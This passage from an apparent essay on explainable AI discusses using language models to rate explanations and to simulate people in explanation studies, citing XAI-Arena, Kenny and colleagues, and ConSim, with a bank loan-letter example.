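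Language models can also rate explanations. In Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues' *XAI-Arena* (2026), a model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's. An earlier comparison, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), found significant differences between models' and people's ratings and concluded that models could not yet replace human judges. Even a model that agreed perfectly with people would only reproduce their ratings, which are a poor guide to what they have understood.

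A strong language model may apply rules too accurately to stand in for people. It can apply a four-rule loan policy without mistakes, whether the policy appears as a list or a table, and the thresholds stay in its input, so it doesn't have to remember them. Kenny and colleagues had a similar problem with a text task, where the models did so well without help that explanations had little left to improve, and they left that task out of their main results. *ConSim* (2025) describes a more modest use. Language models predict a system's output from many different explanations, and researchers use the results to decide which explanations to test with people. A bank with 20 possible layouts for its letter could narrow them down this way, then test two or three on applicants.
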